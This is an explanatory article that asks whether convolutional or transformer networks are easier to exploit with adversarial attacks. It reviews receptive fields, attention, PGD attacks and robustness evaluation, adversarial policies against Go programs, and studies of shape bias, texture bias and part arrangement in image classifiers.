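# Are convolutional or transformer networks easier to exploit with adversarial attacks?

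## How the two architectures process an input, and what counts as an attack

Convolutional networks and transformers are two neural network designs, both used to classify images and to play board games such as Go. A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations on its input. Training adjusts the constants in these operations, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Each layer of a convolutional network (CNN) combines only neighbouring values, so the network needs many layers to bring together information from across the whole input, whereas a transformer can relate any two parts of the input within a single layer.

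Attackers can provoke mistakes in both convolutional and transformer networks. Changes to a photograph too slight for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier give the wrong label, and weak players can beat very strong Go programs by steering them into positions they misjudge. CNNs dominated both image classification and Go when researchers found these failures, so people suspected that CNNs' local processing was the cause and that transformers might fix it. Testing that idea requires knowing what each architecture can compute and what makes an attack on it a fair test.

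### Convolution and its reach

A convolutional layer holds small grids of weights called filters, usually 3×3. The layer slides each filter across the input one place at a time. At every position, it multiplies the nine values under the filter by the same nine weights and adds the results to get the output for that position. Shifting a pattern in the input therefore produces the same response, shifted by the same amount. This property is called translation equivariance.

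After one such layer, each unit (one number in the output grid) depends on a square three points wide, called its receptive field. The next layer combines neighbouring units, so the square widens to five points, and every further layer adds one point on each side. After L layers the square is 2L + 1 points wide. On a 19×19 Go board, the centre is nine points from every edge, so the central unit's receptive field covers the whole board after nine layers. Opposite corners are 18 points apart along each axis, so a stone in one corner can influence the unit at the other after 18 layers. Many image networks need fewer layers to cover the whole input because they also shrink the grid between layers, which multiplies how far each later layer reaches.

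A CNN with enough layers can use information from the whole Go board. The Go program KataGo had a network with 40 convolutional blocks, enough to cover the board, when it first lost to the cyclic attack. In this attack, the opponent lures the program into forming a ring-shaped group of stones whose danger the program misjudges.

But the receptive field is only an outer limit. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated how much each point inside it contributes. In their simplest case, with every weight equal to one and no other operations, a point's contribution is the number of routes from it through the layers to the central unit. Along one axis, two layers give the five points in range 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes. After nine layers, the centre of a Go board has 3,139 × 3,139 routes, nearly ten million, while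 each corner has one. The profile approaches a bell curve, and for these 3×3 filters its standard deviation after L layers is √(2L/3), or about 2.4 points after nine layers and 3.5 after eighteen. Doubling the depth therefore doubles the reach of the receptive field but widens the region that contributes most by only about two fifths.

In two networks studied by Luo and colleagues, training enlarged the region with appreciable influence. The first network had a nominal receptive field of 74×74 pixels and was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 images. The region grew a good deal but still did not fill the image. In the second network, for street scenes, it grew from about 100 pixels across to almost 150, out of a nominal 505.

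### Attention and tokens

Researchers used transformers for language before applying them to images. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which cuts an image into square patches and handles each patch as a language model handles a word. A 224×224 colour image cut into 16×16 patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 768 numbers each. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a learned position vector that marks where the patch came from. One extra token, which has no patch, gathers the information for the final classification.

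In an attention layer, learned matrices turn every token into three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. Stacked row by row these form Q, K and V, and the layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key. QKᵀ contains one score for every pair of tokens, high when the query of one lines up with the key of the other. Dividing by √d keeps long vectors from inflating the scores. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, so that scores of 2, 0 and 0 become roughly 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A token's new content is the average of all the values under those weights. Distance appears nowhere in the formula: the top-left patch can draw most of its content from the bottom-right patch in the very first layer. Each layer runs several of these computations side by side, called heads, and a small network then processes every token separately.

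Attention computes one score per pair of tokens, so 196 patches require 38,416 scores per head. Using one token per pixel would require about 2.5 billion, which is why ViTs work on patches.

A ViT can process a Go board in the same way. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a ViT that takes the same inputs as KataGo's CNNs: 22 yes-or-no features for each point (whose stone is there, recent moves and so on) and 19 numbers about the whole game, such as the rules. They copied the 19 numbers to every point, padded the board from 19×19 to 20×20, and cut it into 2×2 patches, which gives 100 tokens of 164 numbers each. After the last layer, the network maps the tokens back onto the board, and KataGo's usual output layers use them to choose a move and estimate who is winning.

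### What a network can compute and what it learns

A deep enough CNN can combine information from opposite corners of an image, and a transformer can learn to attend only to neighbouring patches. How each behaves in practice depends on its training and its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of solution it learns most readily. Every layer of a CNN has locality and translation equivariance built in. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that a ViT's attention layers are global and its position vectors initially carry no information about which patches are adjacent, so the network has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data.

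In the lowest layers of their trained ViTs, some attention heads attended to most of the image, while others attended mainly to nearby regions, much as an early convolutional layer does. These local heads were less common in hybrid networks, which put convolutional layers before the transformer, presumably because the convolutions had already processed local information.

If a CNN misjudges a large shape, its architecture may have made the right solution hard to learn, or its training may never have rewarded that solution. Training a transformer the same way helps to separate these explanations. If the transformer fails too, the CNN's locality cannot be the whole cause.

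### The attack as a calculation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal conditions. If the model classifies an image x correctly, an altered image z is an adversarial example when the model's highest score on z goes to a wrong class, z is still a valid image, and the distance between x and z is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

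A budget must specify how the distance between the original and altered images is measured. The most common measure, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or eight of the 255 steps of brightness, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Another measure, ℓ2, is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels a lot.

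To find such an image the attacker turns training upside down. Training adjusts the weights θ to make the loss L, a measure of error, small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for the change δ that makes the loss large:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where y is the correct label. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the basic test. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, moves every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and then pulls any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge.

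A two-pixel image can illustrate this. Let x = (0.50, 0.20), and suppose a classifier labels the image "cat" when the score 4x₁ − 6x₂ − 0.55 is positive. The score is 0.25, so the classifier correctly labels it "cat". Set the budget ε = 0.03 and the step size α = 0.02. The loss rises when x₁ falls and x₂ grows, so the first step moves the image to (0.48, 0.22), where the score is 0.05. The second step would move it to (0.46, 0.24), but the budget allows x₁ no lower than 0.47 and x₂ no higher than 0.23. Projection therefore returns the image to (0.47, 0.23), where the score is −0.05 and the label flips. Neither pixel has moved by more than 0.03. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 such values, and the effects of tiny changes in the right directions add up in the score.

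The same calculation supplies the best-known defence. Adversarial training, in the form Mądry and colleagues gave it, solves

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the training data. In practice the trainer attacks each batch of images with PGD and then updates the weights on the attacked versions. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46 per cent accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand attack than to classify clean images.

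Adversarial training has held up against later attacks, but only of the type used in training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it still scales poorly with model size, lowers accuracy on clean images, and does not carry over from one kind of attack to another.

### Measuring robustness

PGD uses gradients, so the attacker needs the model's weights, which is called white-box access. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and either queries the model or prepares the attack on a different model and hopes it transfers. With grey-box access, the attacker can run chosen inputs through the model and read some internal results, but doesn't have the weights.

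Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the strongest possible attack within that budget, because the attack used may have missed some adversarial examples.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to tighten the bound. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and differ in the loss they maximise; a third gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label; and Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients. A model fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. If one attack breaks images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another breaks images 21 to 50, robust accuracy is 50 per cent, though each attack alone would have left 70. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported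 for 48 of 49 published models without random components. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. An adversarially trained network of Mądry's lost only three points, from 47 to 44 per cent.

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and later events have shown they were right to be cautious. The 2018 paper *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines a stricter requirement, the adaptive attack, which the attacker constructs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. This is needed because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

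In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a CNN that viewed each image at several noisy resolutions and pooled predictions from several of its layers. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62 per cent under AutoAttack and 54 per cent under a plain PGD attack with 500 steps. Preparing the attack on a copy with a simpler pooling rule lowered accuracy to 33 per cent, and averaging the gradient over the defence's random noise lowered it to 28. More steps, more averaging and a different loss reduced it to 11. The first version of the attack had a bug that allowed changes ten times over the budget, which Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found.

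In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) thought that a program could not do the work of adapting attacks to each defence. They broke thirteen published defences, most of whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy worked on all thirteen. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) offers partial evidence against their view, with a search tool that clearly beat AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences and roughly matched or beat it on the rest. Even so, *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes randomised groups of models that scored about 91 per cent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and practically zero under an adaptive attack.

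Changing a network's architecture to resist attacks is a defence like any other. If an attack built for a CNN fails on a transformer, this shows only that the attack did not transfer. Finding out whether the transformer is harder to attack requires an attack built for the transformer itself.

### Attacking a player

An attacker can change an image's pixels directly, but can influence a Go program's input only by making legal moves. The program's own replies shape the position as much as the attacker's moves do. Every position that arises is a genuine Go position, so there is no ε. The attack is therefore an adversarial policy, a strategy trained to make one particular agent play badly.

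Tseng and colleagues train their adversary by having it play repeated games against a frozen copy of the victim. The adversary has grey-box access, meaning it can run the victim's network on any position while planning its moves but cannot take gradients through it.

In Go, win rate replaces robust accuracy, and it must be reported with the victim's number of visits, just as robust accuracy must be reported with an attack budget. Visits are the positions a Go program searches before each move, and more visits make it stronger. An adversary that wins nearly every game against a victim using a few visits may win none against one using several thousand. For this reason, Tseng and colleagues also consider whether the victim makes losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much computing it takes to train an adversary that beats it, and how quickly extra search fixes the weakness.

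### What can spoil a comparison

When a transformer withstands an attack that breaks a CNN, the two may differ in more than architecture. Mondal and Jagtap (2026) observe in *In Transformer We Trust?* that early claims for the robustness of ViTs often rested on comparing large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller CNNs. Size alone affects robustness, given what Mądry's group found about capacity. Training data matters too. In the experiments of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, a small ViT did much worse than a comparable CNN after training on 9 million images but better after training on 90 million, so even the ranking on clean images depends on the amount of data.

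The training recipe can favour either architecture. ViTs trained from scratch on ImageNet needed strong regularisation (measures that keep a network from memorising its training examples), and a recipe tuned for CNNs may produce a poor transformer.

Computing power is hard to equalise because matching two networks on one quantity often makes them unequal on another. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs reached the same accuracy as CNNs with a quarter to half of the training compute. In Go, the CNN had the advantage. Tseng and colleagues trained a CNN with 3 million parameters (adjustable weights) that was about as strong as a ViT with 15 million, so two networks of equal size would have differed in playing strength.

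The strength of the attack also matters, because the same attack with the same settings can be close to the strongest possible against one architecture and far from it against the other, particularly where gradients are misleading. A fair test uses the strongest attack anyone can build for each network, at the same budget, and compares the accuracy that remains.

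## Whether image classifiers go by texture or by shape

Much of the suspicion that CNNs miss an object's overall shape comes from one experiment. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and CNNs pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly went by shape and the CNNs mostly by texture. If CNNs classify by texture, an attacker may only need to disturb the texture, and a transformer, with its global attention, might be harder to fool. Later studies have tested most steps of that argument separately.

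A CNN can classify many photographs by texture alone. Geirhos and colleagues report results for BagNets, CNNs whose receptive fields are limited to a small square of the image. With a limit of 9×9 pixels, a BagNet had the right class among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93 per cent for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer CNN with no such limit.

### The cue-conflict test

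The test uses 16 everyday categories, such as bear and clock. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 photographs of textures. For animals, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. For manufactured objects, it was often many copies side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that all four of their CNNs classified correctly.

They then used style transfer to merge pairs of pictures, one of an object and one of a texture. This method adjusts an image until a CNN's responses to it match the responses to the object photograph at each position, and their overall statistics match those for the texture photograph, regardless of position. The result has the object's contours and the other picture's surface. Of the 1,280 images made this way, 80 had the same class for both cues and so no conflict.

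Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. The score, shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports, for example, that a ResNet-50 gave the shape's class for 11.7 per cent of the images and the texture's class for 48.4 per cent. The other 39.9 per cent of its answers matched neither cue. Shape bias excludes those answers, so the network's shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5 per cent.

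People scored 95.9 per cent in the original experiment. The four CNNs, trained on ImageNet in the usual way, scored 42.9 per cent (AlexNet), 31.2 per cent (GoogLeNet), 22.1 per cent (ResNet-50) and 17.2 per cent (VGG-16).

The score is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a model recognises either cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with 8 per cent shape answers and 2 per cent texture answers gets the same score, 80 per cent, as a model with 80 per cent and 20 per cent. The score can also rise just because a model gets worse at recognising textures.

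### What training changes

To find out whether a CNN could learn to use shape, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by redoing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicates the class. After training on these images, the 9×9 BagNet got only 10 per cent right within five guesses, while ResNet-50 got 79 per cent.

The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images had a shape bias of 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the standard network, which has the same architecture. Its top prediction was correct for 60 per cent of ordinary photographs, against 76 per cent for the standard network, but a network trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on photographs was slightly more accurate than the standard one. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias came from the ImageNet data, not from the CNN architecture.

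Hermann and colleagues tested whether CNNs learn texture more easily than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, labelled by one or the other. Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of a different letter, gave the clearest test because the two tasks are equally solvable on them. Both networks learned the large letter (shape) at least as accurately as the small ones (texture), and AlexNet learned it with less data and less training.

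"The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks" traced much of the bias to a routine step in preparing training images. The standard method cuts out a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area, and enlarges it to full size. A small crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur but no recognisable outline, so training on such crops encourages a network to rely on fur. Cropping from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent, and also raised shape bias in the three other CNNs.

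Changing the appearance of the training images had a larger effect. With random colour distortion, blur and noise, ResNet-50 reached 36.1 per cent. Requiring each crop to cover at least 64 per cent of the photograph raised this to 48.7 per cent, applying the changes more often raised it to 55.2, and training three times as long raised it to 62.2. None of this training used stylised images. The changes also lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent.

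SimCLR trains a network, without labels, to represent two altered versions of the same photograph alike. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 37.0 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for ordinary training with labels. When Hermann and colleagues trained with labels and used SimCLR's alterations, the shape bias was 40.4 per cent, so SimCLR's gain probably comes from the alterations rather than the training objective.

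Even texture-biased CNNs carry information about shape in their inner layers. Using the output of ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, a simple classifier could identify the shape in 66 per cent of conflict images and the texture in 81 per cent, where guessing would give about 6. For AlexNet, the figures were 78 per cent for shape and 66 for texture. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) froze all the filters of a CNN trained on photographs and used stylised images to retrain only the scale and offset settings between layers. The number of shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400, because the network had already learned features that respond to shape but had given them little weight.

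### Objections to the test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding. They object that the "texture" in a cue-conflict image also includes colours and fragments of contour. They also note that style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object, so the texture class takes up more of the picture. Finally, the icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

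*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) independently supports the objection about the background. It turned the backgrounds of the original images white and then faded them back in, and ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the strength of the background.

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when one kind of feature is suppressed, instead of putting texture and shape in conflict. They took 50 ordinary photographs from each of the 16 categories and altered them in four ways. They cut each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt its global shape, and used a 6×6 grid to also break up local shape, such as the parts of an object. They smoothed fine texture with a bilateral filter, which preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people did the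 same task, choosing from written class names instead of icons.

Retained accuracy is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. ResNet-50 with basic training classified 95.4 per cent of the originals correctly and about 26 per cent of those shuffled in a 6×6 grid, so it retained 27.6 per cent of its accuracy.

| | Parameters (millions) | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
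|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training (CNN) | 25.6 | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training (CNN) | 25.6 | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 30.0 | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 28.6 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 86.6 | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT (ViT, different training recipe) | 86.6 | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
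| Swin (transformer with local windows) | 87.8 | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP ViT (trained with captions) | 86.6 | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when images were cut into a 6×6 grid and the squares were shuffled. A network that relied only on texture should have lost very little, because a square 37 pixels wide still shows textures such as fur. Burgert and colleagues infer that CNNs trained this way depend mainly on local shape.

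That inference is sound but limited, because the alterations in the table's columns are not equally severe. By the study's measurements, bilateral filtering left about half of a picture's texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of its shape. The loss under filtering may therefore be smaller partly because filtering removes less. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces, and some modern training recipes include similar alterations. Comparing models within a column is safer than comparing columns.

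Part of the original worry remains, because ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy under the 3×3 shuffle, which destroys an object's outline. But people kept 96.5 per cent of theirs, so this test can hardly show that CNNs neglect the outline more than people do.

Kim and colleagues, who rebuilt the test in another way, asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in images from the old set. The participants often disagreed about the textures. Their agreement was 0.73 for shapes but 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who cannot identify a texture can hardly give it as their answer, so the human score of 96 per cent probably overstates people's preference for shape.

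The list of allowed answers also affects the score. When any ImageNet class was allowed, CNNs on average named the shape in 4 per cent of the old images and the texture in 21 per cent. When only the test's own classes were allowed, these figures rose to 20 and 30 per cent.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents the two cues in separate pictures. Ten classes, such as clock and hourglass, test shape, and ten others, such as strawberry and brain coral, test texture. A model scores 1 for ranking the correct class first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Its average on each set is its sensitivity to that cue. On this test ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the old images. The new score measures how well a model can use each cue alone, but not which cue it relies on when both are present, which is what Geirhos and colleagues had asked.

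### Transformers, scale and captions

Hermann and colleagues made the most controlled comparison of convolution with attention. They trained a version of ResNet-50 in which attention replaces every convolutional layer, using the same settings as for the ordinary ResNet-50. Its shape bias was 20.2 per cent, almost the same as the convolutional network's 23.2 per cent. But each position in the attention network attends only to a 7×7 neighbourhood, so the experiment doesn't show whether a ViT's global attention affects shape bias.

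*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a score of 87 per cent for its transformer, ViT-22B, which was a record for an image model at the time. ViT-22B trained on about four billion images before fine-tuning on ImageNet. It had roughly 860 times as many parameters as a standard ResNet-50 and 3,000 times as many training images, so the gap between their scores of 87 and 22 per cent cannot be attributed to architecture. Stylised training raised the ResNet-50's score to within six points of ViT-22B's.

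The suppression results support the same conclusion. The plain ViT kept 63.6 per cent of its accuracy without local shape, and the ResNet-50 with modern training kept 61.8 per cent with less than a third of the parameters. The change of training recipe raised the ResNet-50's figure by 34 points. DeiT and Swin kept about 10 points more than either model, but they are as large as the ViT and were trained differently. EfficientNet shows that a newer CNN can still depend heavily on local shape. Burgert and colleagues do not settle how much of the difference comes from architecture and how much from training.

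They also varied the data while keeping ResNet-50 and the training method fixed. Suppressing texture reduced performance most in networks trained on satellite and aerial images, while most networks trained on medical images depended heavily on colour.

Contrary to the original suspicion, Kim and colleagues found that two other kinds of transformer were more sensitive to shape than the plain ViT. These were Swin, which computes attention within small windows that shift from layer to layer, and CMT, a hybrid network. Kim and colleagues attribute this to better processing of local detail. If they are right, some locality helps a network recognise shapes. The advantage did not appear on the old test, where CMT's score hardly changed and Swin's fell.

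Training with captions also seems to push models towards shape. CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, came closest to people in the suppression study. Its ViT-L/14 version scores about 60 per cent on the cue-conflict images, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024). That paper cites earlier work in which this kind of training raised the shape bias of ViTs but not of CNNs, which hints that architecture and training interact. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape on its own, smaller cue-conflict set when language guides the training of image classifiers.

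Gavrikov and colleagues mainly studied vision-language models, which connect an image network, often CLIP's, to a language model that answers questions. When asked to choose from a list of classes, these models had shape biases between 52.9 and 73.8 per cent. Their scores ranged from 9.5 points below to 7.4 points above those of their own image networks, so the language part changes how the visual cues are used. Rewording the question moved the score between 49 and 72 per cent with no retraining, so a single score describes a model under one particular instruction. Instructions also affect people, whose shape bias fell from 96 to about 70 per cent when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape.

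Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested newer models on seven other conflicts between visual cues. One test used images that combined the coarse pattern of light and dark from one photograph with the fine detail of another. People chose the photograph that supplied the coarse pattern 79.5 per cent of the time, Qwen3.5-9B 55.8 per cent and Gemma-4-12B 44.1 per cent. Fine detail includes much of what the other studies call texture, but it also includes sharp contours, so these figures cannot be converted into measures of shape bias. They do show that current models still weigh visual cues differently from people and from one another.

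### Whether shape bias brings robustness

Geirhos and colleagues thought that classifying by shape would make networks more robust, because noise or snow easily disrupts a surface's texture but leaves the outline fairly stable. Their results seemed to support this. Training on photographs and stylised images together lowered ResNet-50's error score on a standard set of 15 image corruptions, including noise, blur and simulated weather, from 76.7 to 69.3. But stylised training also exposes the network to far more varied images, as well as increasing its shape bias.

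Mummadi and colleagues separated the two effects. They trained copies of ResNet-18, a smaller CNN, on different versions of 20 ImageNet classes. Some versions were edge drawings, which keep an object's contours and remove its texture without adding the variety of painted styles. They then fine-tuned every network on ordinary photographs, except the one trained only on photographs from the start. All the networks reached about 87 per cent accuracy on clean photographs. The table shows how they classified 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those classifications, and their average accuracy under the 15 corruptions.

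| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge drawings, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

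Training on edge drawings made the network far more shape-biased than training on photographs did, but slightly less robust. The most robust network, trained on the blended images, had the lowest shape bias of the five trained on altered images. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that varied styles produce the robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

They describe the edge-trained network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs, but this depends on how shape bias is measured. The edge-trained network gave more shape answers (46 against 34) and scored lower on the usual ratio (75 against 94 per cent). The main conclusion holds on either measure, because the blended network ranks below the other four altered-image networks on both and still withstands corruption best.

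Corruptions such as snow and random noise also differ from attacks because they are applied without regard to the network, whereas PGD searches for the change that most increases the network's error. A network can handle corruptions well and still fail completely under attack, so even a strong link between shape bias and corruption robustness would not have shown that shape-biased networks are harder to attack.

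Shape bias can also be measured in networks that adversarial training has made harder to attack. Kim and colleagues compared 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s with a standard one. On the old cue-conflict images, the adversarially trained networks showed a clear increase in shape preference (p = 0.00005), larger than that of networks trained specifically to use shape. On REFINED-BIAS, shape preference did not change significantly (p = 0.49), and the networks had not become more sensitive to shape or texture.

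The old score may have risen because adversarial training made textures harder for the networks to use. Something similar happened when Kim and colleagues damaged ResNets by storing their numbers with less and less precision. As accuracy fell, the old score rose, indicating a growing preference for shape, while REFINED-BIAS showed declining sensitivity to both cues. Their negative result for adversarial training calls for some caution, because they assumed from the start that such training should not affect shape or texture bias and counted the new test's agreement with that assumption as evidence that the test works.

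## Whether classifiers notice how the parts are arranged

A network can identify the shape in a cue-conflict image without using the whole shape. A trunk and a pair of tusks may be enough for it to choose "elephant", wherever they are in the picture. To test whether a classifier uses the arrangement of an object's parts, researchers keep the parts but change their positions.

### Evidence from small squares

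BagNets, the CNNs that recognise many photographs from squares of 9×9 pixels, are designed to ignore arrangement. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built them in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* by replacing most of the 3×3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1×1 filters. A 1×1 filter covers a single position, so it doesn't enlarge the receptive field. Even in the last convolutional layer, each unit depends on a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, according to the version.

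The network turns each square into 2,048 numbers. A linear classifier multiplies these by weights and adds them up, which gives the square a score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network then averages each class's scores over all the squares and predicts the class with the highest average. An average doesn't depend on order, so the positions of the squares don't affect the prediction. As Brendel and Bethge point out, a picture of five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

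With 17×17-pixel squares, a BagNet had the right class among its top five guesses for 80.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs, about as many as AlexNet. With 33×33-pixel squares, each about 2 per cent of the image's area, it reached 87.6 per cent, against 93 for the ordinary ResNet-50. BagNets often identify the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because many of the tench photographs show someone holding the fish.

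So a model can classify most of ImageNet without using the positions of an image's parts. Brendel and Bethge ran several comparisons to find out whether ordinary CNNs work this way too. The class scores of the 33-pixel BagNet correlated at 0.88 with those of VGG-16. But two accurate classifiers will agree a good deal however they work, and Brendel and Bethge treat this number as only a first hint.

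A better test asks whether distant parts of an image affect each other's contribution. In a BagNet they can't. If greying out a bicycle's front wheel lowers the "bicycle" score by 2 and greying out the saddle lowers it by 1, then greying out both lowers it by exactly 3, provided the two are more than one square apart. Writing ℓ(x) for the class score of image x and δᵢ for each separate change,

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σ δᵢ) = Σ [ ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ) ]

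A network that relies on how the wheel and the saddle are positioned relative to each other should break this equality. To test this, Brendel and Bethge replaced regularly spaced squares, covering about a quarter of the image, with their average colour and compared the two sides of the equation. VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet, with little interaction between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate CNNs showed more interaction.

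They also covered the 100 small patches that a BagNet scored as most important and recorded how confident other networks remained in their original answers. When the 17-pixel BagNet chose the patches, average confidence fell to 0.15 for VGG-16, 0.26 for ResNet-50 and 0.37 for ResNet-152, a much deeper version of ResNet-50. Confidence fell less when any of four standard methods that inspect the tested network itself chose the patches. The BagNet had therefore found the regions that mattered to these networks without access to the networks themselves.

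VGG-16 still classified 79.4 per cent of images correctly after a texture-synthesis program had scrambled them, compared with 90.1 per cent of the originals, while people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program works by matching VGG-16's own internal statistics and so tends to preserve whatever VGG-16 uses. The same program fails on ResNets, and nobody fully understands why. On the whole, the comparisons suggest that VGG-16 works much like a BagNet and that arrangement may matter more in the deeper CNNs.

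### Rearranged silhouettes

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) removed texture by testing VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, on 40 black silhouettes against a white background. The network's top five labels included the right one for 20 of them. It must have used something about the outline, since the silhouettes contained nothing else.

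To find out what, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised (a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin) and altered each in two ways. In one version they moved the parts around, which kept most of the local outline but destroyed the overall form. In the other they kept the overall form but gave the whole outline a sawtooth edge. Two groups of ten students, one for each kind of alteration, wrote down what they saw. The students also saw intact silhouettes of other objects, mixed in with the altered six, and the intact results in the people's rows below are for those objects.

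| | Intact silhouettes | Parts rearranged | Sawtooth edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one second's viewing | 97% | 23% | 92% |
| People, unlimited viewing | 95% | 37% | 97% |
| VGG-19, right label in top five | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The contrast is striking, but it comes from only six pictures and one network. The scoring also differs between the rows. A person could decline to call a rearranged camel a camel, and everyone in the study remarked that the rearranged objects weren't real examples of the thing. VGG-19 couldn't decline, because it must divide its confidence among 1,000 classes.

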